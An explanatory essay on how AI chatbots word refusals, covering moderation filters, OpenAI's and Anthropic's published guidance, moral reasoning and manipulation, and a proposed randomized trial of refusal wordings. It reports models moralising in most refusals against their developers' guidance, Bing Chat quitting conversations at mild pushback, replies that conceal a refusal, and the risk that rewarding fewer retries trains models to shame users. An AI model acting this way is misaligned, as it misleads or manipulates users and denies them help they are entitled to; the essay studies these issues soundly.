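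Sometimes the model didn't make the decision to refuse. Earlier research that Dai and colleagues cite suggests that ChatGPT has used a separate moderation system to check both the user's message and the model's answer, and that the user sees the answer only if both pass.

This second system can react to content that the model would accept. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a Wikipedia text about Joe Biden's family that described the car accident in which his first wife and daughter died. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the content the tool flagged. Other services can stop a request even earlier. In *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), Meta's chatbot blocked a conversation before it could start.

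If a user asks the model why a filter blocked their request, the model may have no record of what happened. It can then only guess, and a guess about privacy or the law will sound just like a real explanation. Error messages can mislead too. DeepSeek's system labelled some blocked requests as invalid, even though researchers had formatted them correctly.

hadad recommends a simple notice that safeguards have flagged the request and the AI can't continue. Such a notice is accurate on all three tests. Providers may hesitate to add more, because a detailed reason may reveal where a limit lies. But the short notice doesn't tell a wrongly flagged user what the filter objected to, and it gives an undecided user nothing to think about.

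## Should a model reason morally with someone it has refused?

A model should usually save moral argument for users who want it. When it refuses, it can still say who might get hurt, which gives the user something to consider without judging them. This answer rests mostly on ethical arguments, because nobody has measured how moral reasoning affects refused users. Developers broadly agree with it in their published guidance, but their models often don't follow that guidance.

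### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. One of the defaults in the first version, from 2024, was "Don't try to change anyone's mind", as the blogger Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has more detailed advice on refusals:

- If a full answer would contain something restricted, the model should briefly explain why it can't give one, then help as far as it safely can.
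- If the user has openly stated an illicit aim, the model should simply refuse, with a line such as "Sorry, I can't help with" and the name of the task.
- Either way, it should never be preachy or comment on itself, for example by mentioning that OpenAI trained it.

Under this advice, a user who asks only how to get into the email account would receive a reason, but one who adds "I want to see what they've been saying about me" has stated the aim and may get a bare refusal. This is odd because someone who blurts out a motive in anger may be undecided, and a reason could still persuade them, while a determined user has an incentive to hide the motive.

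In its worked examples, OpenAI distinguishes giving an ethical reason from moralising. When a user asks for racist jokes, a good reply declines, adds that the model doesn't write content that insults people based on race, and offers other jokes. A bad reply begins "I can't in good conscience condone racism" and tells the user to treat everyone with kindness. Both replies give an ethical reason, but the good one uses it to describe the content rather than to instruct the user. In another example, OpenAI rejects "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that", which gives no reason, because the tone might still seem judgemental.

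The rule against self-commentary also discourages "My guidelines don't allow this". OpenAI says it is transparent about its rules mainly through the public Model Spec. When it released an earlier version, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it meant the Spec to cover all the reasons its models refuse. A user could then look up the rule behind a refusal, though few people read documents of this kind.

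In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of its detailed style guidance, and style should now adapt to what people prefer. The 2025 advice on refusals was among the style rules, so its exact wording may no longer apply.

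In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In a new passage directly relevant to moral reasoning, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism, but it also lets the model raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can say so, but it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

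That is more permissive than "Don't try to change anyone's mind". However, someone who regrets sending an angry email mainly regrets it for their own sake, and the model can still help send it. In the case of the ex-partner's inbox, the harm would fall on someone else and the model has already refused, so the only open question is what the user does next.

Anthropic's equivalent is a long statement of the values it wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, calls for help that treats people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". It also warns that if Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even where this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn to care more about "covering myself" than about them. Requiring a moral warning in every refusal could plausibly have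 the same effect.

Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage that lets Claude keep its reasons for declining to itself if it thinks this is prudent. Claude must still be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". A conscientious objector can refuse on moral grounds without trying to convert anyone. A Lawfare writer highlights the constitution's comparison of Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate safety codes. OpenAI's 2025 advice made a brief explanation the norm, while Anthropic lets the model choose whether to explain.

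The models' behaviour is harder to reconcile with either document. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 passed negative judgement in 61% of its refusals and Claude Opus 4.6 in 82%. A short judgement isn't necessarily preachy, so these figures don't measure how often the models broke the guidance, but they do show that both models routinely judge requests when they refuse, even though their developers ask for restraint. Models depart from published guidance on other subjects too. *SpecEval* checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models don't fully follow their published guidance.

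### Safe completions leave less to explain

OpenAI calls partial help with a brief explanation a "safe completion". Its models have preferred this to outright refusal in most cases since GPT-5, which came out in 2025. For the email request, it would work as follows:

1. The model identifies the part of a full answer that it shouldn't give, which here is how to get into someone else's account.
2. It briefly explains why it is leaving that part out.
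3. It gives the rest, such as how the email service's official recovery process works or how to ask an ex-partner for shared documents.

The decision depends on what the answer would contain, so the model doesn't have to judge first whether the user is honest. Someone who shares the account can use the official recovery process, in which the email service checks their claim, and may not care why the model withheld anything else. The model also has less reason to voice suspicion if its reply doesn't depend on it.

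Safe completions are less useful to someone who wants to read the messages, because the restricted part is what they asked for. The short explanation may then be the only part of the reply that affects what they do.

A safe completion can also leave the user unaware that the model has refused. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for content that makes a competitor look bad. The model offers to write about the strengths of the user's own product and asks where it does better, without saying that it has refused anything. Mowshowitz noticed something similar in an example from the first Model Spec, where the model avoided saying that it wouldn't help with an off-topic request.

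Little is at stake with the competitor. But if someone asks how to get into an ex-partner's email and receives only tips on securing their own, they may assume the model misunderstood and ask again, which a developer doesn't want. Anthropic avoids this problem by requiring Claude to be open about not helping.

### Arguments for giving moral reasons

Explaining a refusal treats the user as someone who could see the point and change course, which is a form of respect even if they disagree. But respect can also mean leaving people alone. Most adults who want to read an ex-partner's mail know that the ex-partner would object, and hearing so from a chatbot is faintly insulting. This is a good reason not to state the obvious, but a much weaker reason to withhold a fact the user may have overlooked, such as the danger to someone who is trying to keep their distance.

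Reasons also make a refusal easier to challenge. If the model explains that it won't help because the email account belongs to someone else, a user who shares the account can reply "It's my account too". After a bare refusal, they would have to guess why the model refused. Dishonest users can give the same reply, and the model can't tell the difference, but it can direct everyone who makes the claim to the official recovery process without having to believe them. This helps the co-owner and gives an intruder nothing that the email service hasn't already made public. A challenge is more dangerous when no one else checks the facts, such as when a user claims to be a chemist and asks for the recipe for a poison.

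The most practical argument is that the conversation may be the only chance to raise an objection before the harm happens, since the user may not have told anyone else about the plan. The benefit is probably small, but a sentence takes little time to read. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 people who make this request are undecided, and that a moral reason affects about 1.4 in 100 of them, as moral letters did with taxpayers. One or two people would then drop the idea, and about 998 would read a sentence that did nothing for them. That seems worthwhile if a break-in could expose someone in hiding, but much less so if the request is for help copying a film.

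The same calculation makes longer arguments harder to justify. A paragraph takes more of every reader's time and patience than a sentence, so it is worth including only if it prevents noticeably more break-ins.

### Objections to moral reasoning, and replies

The user asked for help with an email account, not ethical advice. A person who offered such advice unprompted would seem rude, and a company that did so through its product might seem worse. The best reply to this objection is that the plan also affects the ex-partner, who has no say in the conversation. A bystander who heard the plan could reasonably mention the ex-partner. This justifies speaking up about harm to others, but not commenting on the user's character or on choices that mainly affect the user, such as what to eat.

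A model may also have misread an innocent request. A plain refusal then wastes some of the user's time, but a moral argument also accuses them of wrongdoing. Conditional wording such as "if this isn't your account" helps because a co-owner can see that the point doesn't apply to them. A long argument is hard to keep conditional, because after three sentences about trust and boundaries the user will conclude that they are being accused, even if the first sentence began with "if".

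People also disagree about morals. Some couples share every password and see nothing wrong with reading each other's mail, while others would end a relationship over it. John Rawls argued that a state should justify its basic laws with reasons that citizens of different moral outlooks could accept. That test is also useful for choosing which reasons to give in a refusal, even though a chatbot provider isn't a state. Almost everyone accepts that it is bad to expose a frightened person to someone they have fled, but far fewer would agree that reading a partner's mail is always a betrayal. A model that gives only widely accepted reasons avoids most of the disagreement, though not all of it, since people also differ over what counts as harm. Someone who thinks that a film studio loses nothing from one illegal copy won't accept a harm-based reason against copying.

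This disagreement is more serious because chatbots reach so many people. Someone with a disapproving friend probably has other friends with other opinions, but when a widely used model puts the same wrong or one-sided argument to millions of people, nobody is there to offer another view. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) expresses a related worry about "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

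Supporters of moral reasoning can answer that refusing is already a moral decision on the same scale. If a company's model turns down millions of requests without giving a reason, the company's values still shape the outcome, and people have less to criticise. This is a strong argument for explaining a refusal but a weaker one for trying to change the user's mind, because a company can decide what it will help with without campaigning for its view. A pharmacist who won't sell someone a third box of painkillers should be willing to explain why, but doesn't have to persuade the customer.

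Finally, argument can turn a refusal into a negotiation. Someone who hears a reason can attack it, and if the model concedes a point, the user may expect help in return. The model can prevent this by separating the reason from the decision: "I'm happy to talk about why, but I won't help with getting into the account." But discussing a decision that can't change may seem pointless or insincere, so the model should say which parts are open. New facts about who owns the account might change what it can offer, but a better argument that jealousy justifies getting into it won't.

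A developer could also let the model leave when the discussion goes in circles. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes a tool that lets Claude Opus 4 end a conversation. Anthropic introduced it out of concern for the model's possible welfare. The model may use it only as a last resort, after trying many times to redirect the conversation and warning the user. Microsoft's Bing Chat could also end conversations, and one version of its instructions told it to do so at any sign of confrontation or tension. Users complained that it did this too often. Someone who pushes back once after a refusal is disagreeing, and a model that left at that point would have treated an innocent co-owner's correction as abuse.

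### Is it better to cite the policy?

A model that says "I don't help with getting into other people's accounts" avoids most of these problems. It doesn't claim moral authority over the user, and its wording suggests that it treats users consistently. It can also make clear that a company is responsible for the rule, so users who object know whom to blame. A moral argument can obscure this by making the refusal look like the chatbot's personal opinion.

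Citing a rule can be evasive. "My guidelines don't allow this" tells users that someone made a decision but gives them no reason they could accept, so they can obey the rule or work around it but have no basis for agreeing with it. The wording is also the same whether the rule protects a stalking victim or the provider's profits.

Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic tries to explain any rules it wants Claude to follow, and would like Claude to agree with the reasoning. They expect a few well-understood rules to carry over to new situations better than unexplained constraints do. Explanations might help users in the same way. A user who understands the danger to the ex-partner can work out that the same objection applies to putting tracking software on the ex-partner's phone, which they couldn't learn from being told only that the model won't help with email accounts. The comparison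 has limits, since Anthropic can train Claude on its explanations thousands of times and a user reads a refusal once.

The best policy reasons therefore include the purpose of the rule: "I don't help with getting into other people's accounts, because it can put them at risk." OpenAI's approved reply about racist jokes is much the same. It describes what the model doesn't write in a way that makes the reason obvious.

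Sometimes the policy is the only honest reason for a refusal. Anthropic's developer guide cites commercial terms as the reason its filters block requests that could help build competing AI models. If a model claimed instead that the refusal protected the public, it would be giving a false reason in order to sound more principled.

### Reasoning and manipulation

Reasoning offers people considerations they can examine and reject. Manipulation works by other means, such as playing on loneliness, exaggerating a danger or leaving out facts that would weaken the case. The difference matters more for a chatbot than for a leaflet because a chatbot can adapt its appeal to the person. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's guidance now covers how a model should use memories of earlier conversations to understand what people want. A model could also use those memories to find the appeal that would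 hurt most, such as mentioning a user's daughter to make the user feel ashamed.

One useful test of a moral appeal is whether it would still work if the model described what it was doing. Saying "I'm telling you about the danger to your ex-partner because I hope it will change your mind" is a little awkward, but the danger is still real. Saying "I'm mentioning your daughter because guilt usually works on you" would undermine the appeal. The appeal should also be true, relevant and no more alarming than the facts justify. "Your ex will end up dead if you do this" goes beyond the facts unless the conversation contains evidence of violence.

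Appeals to emotion can pass these tests. An ex-partner's fear is part of the harm, so a description that left it out would be less accurate. But a model shouldn't invent feelings of its own. "I'm so disappointed in you" pressures the user by suggesting a relationship the model may not be able to have.

Developers could unintentionally train models to manipulate users. If a company rewards its model whenever a refused user doesn't try again, and shaming people makes them close the chat, the model may learn to shame them. The company couldn't tell from its figures whether the model had shamed users or reasoned well with them. In the petition experiments, a mixture of persuasive tactics won more signatures than information alone. A company that limits its models to honest reasons may have to accept that they persuade fewer people. OpenAI has committed itself to something like this limit, since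 its 2025 Model Spec rules out using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

### One sentence, an offer to explain, or a full argument

Developers can choose something between silence and a moral discussion. The table applies the main options to three people who send the same email request. The entries are predictions, not findings.

| Reply | Innocent co-owner | Undecided user | Determined user |
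|---|---|---|---|
| One factual sentence about harm | Can see that it doesn't apply and correct the model, but may feel suspected | Learns of the harm while still deciding | Ignores it, or learns something useful if it is too specific |
| Reasons only on request | Has to ask what went wrong | May leave without asking | Can ask in order to look for a weak point |
| Full moral argument | Has to answer an accusation | May reconsider or dig in | Gets a chance to bargain |

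The single factual sentence has the best overall effect, but its wording needs care. "An inbox can show where someone lives now" is concrete, which should help it get attention, but a stalker could also learn from it where to look for an address. Most stalkers would think of that themselves, but the problem is worse with technical subjects, where explaining exactly how something hurts people can amount to instructions. It is safer to name the harm without the mechanism, as in "Getting into someone's email after a breakup can put them in danger," which is less vivid but doesn't help a determined user.

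If the model gives reasons only on request, nobody receives unwanted ethical advice. It might write "I can't help with getting into this account, but I can explain why if you'd like." However, few users in Kireyev's logs continued after a refusal, and an undecided user who closes the chat never hears the reason. This option suits requests where the reason is long or contested, or where little harm would follow if the user never heard it.

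A model can also use the two approaches in sequence, starting with a factual sentence and a lawful alternative, and discussing morals only if the user raises them. It can't tell at first which of the three people it is dealing with, but their next messages will often differ.

The co-owner writes that the couple has used the account for years and that it contains their tax papers. The model has no moral accusation to withdraw, so it just apologises for the misunderstanding and explains the recovery process.

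The undecided user writes, "They lied to me for a year. I deserve to know." This is a moral claim, so the user can hardly object to a moral reply. The model could acknowledge that being lied to hurts, ask what the user hopes to find, and point out that the ex-partner's messages may also contain other people's secrets. It should also grant that the user may be right to think they deserve an explanation, and wrong only about how to get it. If the user loses interest, the model should drop the subject.

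The determined user writes that the request is for a novel and asks for the exact steps. The model can help with the scene, leave out instructions that would work on a real account, and say that it has left them out. Repeating the moral point would achieve little, since the user has already heard it and is now trying to get around the refusal. A determined user could copy the co-owner's reply, but would get only the official recovery process.

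### When the user is the person at risk

The strongest justification for giving moral reasons is that the user might hurt someone else, which doesn't apply to a request about self-harm. Suppose the person asking about the email account adds that they don't want to live without their ex-partner. A model that answered with a sentence about the ex-partner's rights would miss the more urgent part of the message.

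Moral reasons that work in other refusals can harm someone who is suicidal. "Think about what this would do to your family" is a harm-based reason and may well be true, but someone who already feels like a burden could take it as more evidence that they have failed. Supporters of the appeal could reply that thoughts of family keep some people alive. That is a reason for the model to ask what has helped the person through bad times before, so that they can mention their family if it helps, without the model having to use it as an argument.

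The model should respond with care and without judgement, but still refuse to discuss methods of self-harm. It should refuse clearly in one short sentence and devote the rest of the reply to the person: "I won't go into ways of hurting yourself. It sounds as if you're in a lot of pain, and I'd like to hear what happened." It can then ask whether the person is in immediate danger and tell them how to reach a crisis service.

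A bare refusal is a poor choice in this case, even though it avoids moralising, because the user could read it as one more rejection. Ending the conversation would be worse. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 4, as Ensign and colleagues record them, forbid the model from using its exit tool when someone may be at risk of suicide or self-harm, however many times it has tried to redirect them.

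## How could the effects be measured?

A provider could measure many of these effects, without giving anyone harmful help, by randomly varying the wording of refusals it would give anyway. The trial would need thousands of refused users per wording to detect a modest change in retries, and tens of thousands to detect a change in later violations. It would not capture what users do on other services, so that would require smaller studies of volunteers.

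### The proposed trial

The model decides whether to refuse before anything random happens. The provider's system then does the following:

1. It checks that the request is on one of the trial's topics, such as getting into accounts, and that all four wordings would be true. Requests that mention self-harm or an emergency stay out of the trial, as do users who appear to be minors.
2. If the user is new to the trial, it assigns them at random to bare, harm-based, rule-based or legal wording. They keep that wording for every later refusal.
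3. It shows a refusal that people wrote in advance for that topic and wording.
4. It records what the user does next.

Kireyev points out that an experiment on whether to refuse is hard to justify, because the provider would have to answer some risky requests on purpose. A trial that compares explanations for refusals avoids that problem because the model withholds the same help from every group.

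The refusals should differ only in the reason they give. For the email request, each could begin "I can't help with getting into this account," give the reason in a 15-word sentence, and end "I can explain how the official recovery process works."

| Group | Middle sentence |
|---|---|
| Bare | "This reply covers your whole message, and you can keep using the chat as usual." |
| Harm-based | "Getting into another person's email can expose their private messages and put them in danger." |
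| Rule-based | "Our published rules don't let this assistant help anyone get into another person's email account." |
| Legal | "Getting into another person's email without their permission is against the law in many countries." |

The bare refusal includes filler, which reads a little oddly, because without it any difference from the other groups could be due to length. A provider with enough users could add a fifth group that sees no middle sentence. Comparisons among the three reasons are easier to interpret than comparisons with the bare refusal, because all three mention another person's email, which gives the user the same hint about what went wrong.

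Fixed wording is less specific than a reply written for a particular message, but if the model wrote the refusals, the harm-based ones would often pass judgement as well. Researchers would need to detect this reliably, and automated labels may not be good enough. When Li and colleagues checked Claude Opus 4.8 as a coder, it found only 6 of the 20 refusals in which people saw the model recommending a morally better alternative. Fixing the tone in advance is easier. Before the trial, people who don't know its purpose could rate the four wordings for politeness and clarity, and researchers could use a reactance scale to check whether one sounds more threatening than the others.

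### Deciding what counts as a retry

Coders would look at the first thing each user does after the refusal and answer these questions in order:

1. Did the user send anything else within 24 hours, in the same chat or a new one? If not, the code is *abandonment*.
2. Would a full answer to the new message provide what the model withheld? If not, the code is *acceptance* when the user takes up the alternative and *other* when they complain or change the subject.
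3. Does the message conceal that it asks for the same thing, or contradict what the user wrote earlier? If so, the code is *disguised retry*.
4. Does the message add facts that could make the request legitimate? If so, the code is *honest clarification*. If not, it is *plain repeat*, which includes pressing the button for a new reply.

A user's statement that the couple has shared the account for years counts as a clarification because nothing in the conversation contradicts it. Coders can't check whether it is true, so "honest" here means only that the user's story is consistent. The main outcome would be the share of users who make a plain repeat or a disguised retry. Clarifications should not be counted in that share because a good refusal might increase them.

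Coders shouldn't see the refusal or know which group the user was in. They will sometimes guess the group anyway, because users quote the reason back ("I know it's illegal, but..."). If coders write down their guesses, researchers can check whether the results hold without the messages that prompted them.

Two people should code the same 500 or so messages separately. Researchers can then calculate Cohen's kappa:

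κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of messages on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each code. If they agree on 90% and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The researchers should calculate kappa separately for disguised retries. If only 2% of messages are disguised retries, two coders who never used that code would always agree on whether it applied, yet miss every disguised retry. Once the coders agree well, a language model could code the remaining messages, with people checking a sample from each group.

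Two outcomes need a longer follow-up. A *later violation* is a separate breach of the provider's rules on another day within 90 days, confirmed by staff who don't know which group the user is in. An *account ban* is a decision by the same staff to close the account.

The trial should count both outcomes as a share of everyone assigned to each group, including people who stopped using the service. Even then, a wording that drives people away would appear to reduce violations, because people who have left can't break the rules there, so the trial should also report how much each group kept using the service. A wording that teaches people to hide their aims would also lower the count, because the provider would detect fewer violations. Neither outcome shows whether anyone broke into an account.

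### How many users would the trial need?

To compare two groups on a yes-or-no outcome, the number of users needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two groups. The value of *z*₁ depends on the significance level. At 5%, it is 1.96, and a trial will report a difference that doesn't exist one time in 20. The value of *z*₂ depends on power, the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. For 80% power it is 0.84.

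Suppose 30% of users retry after a bare refusal and 27% after a harm-based one:

1. The squared term is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.
2. The term in square brackets is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.4071.
3. The squared difference is 0.03² = 0.0009.
4. The trial needs 7.85 × 0.4071 / 0.0009, or about 3,550 users per group.

Four groups allow six comparisons, and each could produce a false positive by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For six comparisons, this raises *z*₁ to 2.64. If researchers compare each reason only with the bare refusal, there are three comparisons and *z*₁ is 2.39.

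| Outcome | Rates compared | Users per group, one comparison | Three comparisons | Six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 30% and 27% | 3,550 | 4,740 | 5,480 |
| Disguised retry | 2% and 1.8% | 73,100 | 97,600 | 112,800 |
| Later violation | 0.5% and 0.4% | 70,300 | 93,800 | 108,500 |

Holm's method is slightly less strict. It tests the smallest p-value against 5% divided by six, the next against 5% divided by five, and so on until one fails. Nahar and colleagues used it for their planned comparisons of refusals.

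The 30% retry rate is an assumption. The rate in Kireyev's logs was much lower, though it covers only the next message in the same chat. If disguised retries are as rare as 2%, only a large provider could detect a one-tenth drop in their rate.

The same formula shows why small trials leave so much unsettled. With *n* people per group and rates near *p*, the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect is

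*d* = 2.80 × √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

With 80 people per group and rates near 45%, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more. The first decoy-site trial had groups of about this size, so it couldn't rank the warnings.

Coding mistakes also increase the number of users needed. Suppose the automated coder catches 85% of retries and wrongly counts 5% of other users as retrying. A true fall in the retry rate from 30% to 27% then looks like a fall from 29% to 26.6%, and the trial needs about 5,500 users per group for one comparison instead of 3,550. This assumes the coder's error rates are the same in every group. If it catches more of the retries that mention the law, for instance, the trial could show a difference between groups that doesn't exist.

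Repeat users can make a dataset look much larger than it is. Kireyev's data on GPT-3.5 Turbo contained 29,936 conversations from 10,130 users. Allowing for repeat users made the margin of error 6.55 times as wide, so the conversations gave about as much information as 700 independent ones (29,936 / 6.55²). The trial should assign wording by user and count each user once. Some people will still have several accounts and see more than one wording, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of any effect.

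### Could existing chat logs answer the question?

Kireyev's method relies on chance differences in whether a model refuses. A researcher could adapt it by keeping only the refusals and treating the kind of reason given as varying by chance. For example, a model might cite harm in one conversation and its guidelines in another, even though the users wrote almost the same words.

The researcher would label the reason in each refusal, with separate codes for harm and law, which Li and colleagues' codebook combines. For each reason *k*, a statistical model would use the prompt to predict *e*ₖ, the chance that the refusal gives that reason, and *m*ₖ, the chance that the user retries after it. The estimated retry rate if every refusal had given reason *k* is then:

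rate for *k* = average of [*m*ₖ + *R*ₖ(*Y* − *m*ₖ) / *e*ₖ]

For each reason, the retry rate is the share of refusals giving that reason after which the user retried. Subtracting the rate for one reason from the rate for another gives the estimated effect of switching from the first reason to the second.

Such a study would be cheap. Kireyev put the cost of labelling refusals at about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, and companies that build products on someone else's model could use their own logs. However, the assumptions are harder to defend when studying the reasons given for refusals than when studying the refusals themselves.

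Chance plausibly decides whether a model refuses a borderline request, but the reason it gives is more likely to depend on details of the message. A user who mentions the guidelines may get a reply about guidelines, and one who sounds hostile may get a lecture. Both users might also be unusually likely to retry. The numbers that represent each prompt may not capture tone.

If a model's harm-based refusals are also longer and more judgemental than its rule-based ones, comparing them measures the combined effect of reason, length and tone. Kireyev acknowledges a similar problem with the original method, which treats all refusals as the same even though they differ in wording and length.

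The method also works only if every kind of prompt has a realistic chance of getting every reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals in Li and colleagues' data, which leaves little to compare. Rare reasons also make the estimate unstable. If a prompt has a 2% chance of getting a legal reason and a predicted retry rate of 10%, one user who retries after getting a legal reason contributes 0.10 + 0.90 / 0.02, or about 45, to an average that should lie between 0 and 1.

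The logs may be too small. Kireyev's largest set contained 5,943 refusals. If 6% of them cited policy, as in Li and colleagues' data, that would be about 360, fewer than the 500 refusals Kireyev required to include a model in the main results.

Finally, a user who retries may see several reasons within a few minutes, so their reaction to one may depend on the others. In Kireyev's three largest sets from the WildChat collection, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs of conversations came from the same internet address. Using only each user's first refusal would reduce this problem but discard much of the data. Log analysis could therefore help identify which wordings to test in a trial, but the trial would still be necessary.

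### Displacement

Many people can easily take a refused request elsewhere. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that about half use chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI, and smaller shares use three others. All seven shares add up to 116%, so the average chatbot user uses more than two services.

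Suppose citing legal consequences in a refusal cuts the share of users who retry on the provider's own service from 30% to 27%, while the share who take the request to another chatbot rises from 10% to 12%. If no user does both, the total share who try again falls by one percentage point, from 40% to 39%, but the provider's own data would show a fall of three points.

To measure displacement, in which users take a refused request to another chatbot, researchers need participants who agree to have their use of more than one service observed. Participants could install a browser extension that records when they open another chatbot after a refusal and, with their permission, whether they repeat the request there. A panel with 1,000 people per group could detect a rise in displacement from 10% to about 14%, but not from 10% to 12%. It could therefore rule out a large shift to other chatbots,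 but a smaller shift might still cancel most of the benefit.

Advertising companies already have some of the data needed to follow refused users to other chatbots. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined 25 general-purpose chatbots and found that more than 70% of the traffic to trackers, which collect data about visitors, went to four companies. Google and Meta each received information about the content of conversations from eight platforms. Researchers shouldn't use this data to follow refused users, because those users never agreed to it. Competing providers could instead share totals, such as how many requests of a certain type each received during the trial, but one provider's trial would probably be too small to noticeably change another's totals.

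### Other ways the trial could mislead

A refusal can change the model's later replies as well as the user's behaviour, since the model rereads the conversation before each reply. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that a model's own earlier refusal makes some model families more likely to comply afterwards and others less likely. The wording of a refusal can also matter. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), AI agents were given unanswerable questions and a search tool that refused to return results. Two of the agents declined to guess in an average of 83.7% of cases when the refusal included an explanation, and 79.5% when it didn't. With a direct instruction, the figure was 92.5%.

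If a model complies more often after one of the four wordings, users may keep trying because it works. Some users could also receive harmful help, so before the trial the provider should test the model's later replies after each wording and drop any wording that makes the model more likely to comply. During the trial, the system could show the model the same neutral refusal in every group while users see their assigned wording, but the model would then lack context if a user replied to the reason. It is simpler to base the main outcome on the user's first message after the refusal, which comes before the model replies again.

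Wrongly flagged requests can make an effect harder to detect. If half the refused users have legitimate purposes and the stated reason doesn't change whether they retry, a fall of three percentage points in the retry rate among the rest becomes 1.5 points overall. The trial then needs about 14,400 users per group for one comparison. Reviewers who haven't seen the refusal or anything after it could sort requests into harmful, unclear and harmless, so that researchers can report results for each type separately. Detecting a difference in the effect between two equally large types takes about four times as many users as detecting an overall effect of the same size. For harmless requests, the most useful outcome to measure is whether users eventually got the help they wanted.

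Effects may also fade as the wording becomes familiar. Nahar and colleagues found that reasons helped less when refusals were frequent, but their participants typically finished in under 17 minutes, so the study can't show what happens over months. In the proposed trial, each user sees the same wording throughout, and researchers could compare the groups in the first week and again after three months. They should compare everyone in each group. Comparing only people who had received ten refusals would be misleading, because the wording affects who stays and tries that often.

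### Role-play, panels and simulated users

Researchers outside the large providers will usually have to study people who know they are in an experiment. Role-play is cheap and safe, but participants may not feel the motive they are assigned. In the ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected, the kind of reply explained about 22% of the variation in how ethical participants judged the reply to be, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. Either the user's intent hardly affects such judgements, or the scenarios had too little detail to make participants feel it.

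A paid panel can give people a real incentive to seek help that a chatbot refuses. For example, participants could earn a bonus in a quiz, with a chatbot available for general help. If they asked it for the answers, it would refuse, in wording that varied at random. They could then ask again, give up or get the answers from a second chatbot. Each answer obtained this way would take a few pence from another participant. The refusal could therefore truthfully cite a small harm to someone else or a quiz rule, but the panel couldn't test a legal reason honestly because there would be no equivalent of the law.

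*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) shows that such studies can be large. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a model and then made decisions, some involving money. An ethics committee oversaw the work, which kept any harm small. Results differed by subject and country, so a finding about quiz answers in Britain might not apply to email accounts in India.

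Panels can also measure how responses vary with personal traits, which a provider's logs rarely record. Nahar and colleagues asked participants how much they disliked uncertainty. Explanations were associated with higher overall satisfaction among people with an average or strong dislike of it, but not among those who tolerated it well.

Simulated users, which are language models that play the part of a person, are the weakest option. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 of them with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 for similarity to real people, while groups of real people scored 92.7 for similarity to one another. The simulators were too cooperative, and when the assistant made a mistake they tended to change course without objecting. A study of refusals mainly measures whether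 people push back, so a simulator that rarely does would make any wording look effective.

Other comparisons have also found differences between simulated and real users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones and found that the simulated users gave more praise and disclosed more about themselves. Because they volunteer their circumstances, simulated users would appear to clarify more often than real people do. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. That is three times the difference in retries that the proposed trial aims to detect. The simulators also represented speakers of African American and Indian English less well. Simulated users could still help researchers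 find faults in the software before real users see it.

### Consent, privacy and false threats

Asking people for consent just before refusing them would change how they react, so a provider could instead announce in advance that it tests the wording of refusals, let users opt out, and publish the results. An independent ethics committee should decide whether that is enough. The risks are lower than in many experiments because providers already choose how to word refusals, and all the users would have been refused anyway. But a wording could still distress some people or make them more determined, so a separate board should review the results during the trial and halt any wording that seems to increase violations.

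Refused requests can be very sensitive. Someone who asks about an ex-partner's email may reveal an affair, an address or a history of abuse. Most researchers need only the code assigned to each message, so the text could stay with a few trained coders at the provider. Published results should cover large groups. Kireyev published mainly totals and noted that people who had agreed to release their chats hadn't specifically anticipated this kind of research. If coders find a credible threat to someone's life, the provider's normal safety procedure should apply, whichever study group the user is in.

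The legal wording must be true for every user who sees it. A lawyer should check it for each country in the trial, and the trial should exclude topics on which the law is unclear. The wording must not include "We will report you" unless the provider would do so, even if a false threat would make a stronger test of deterrence.

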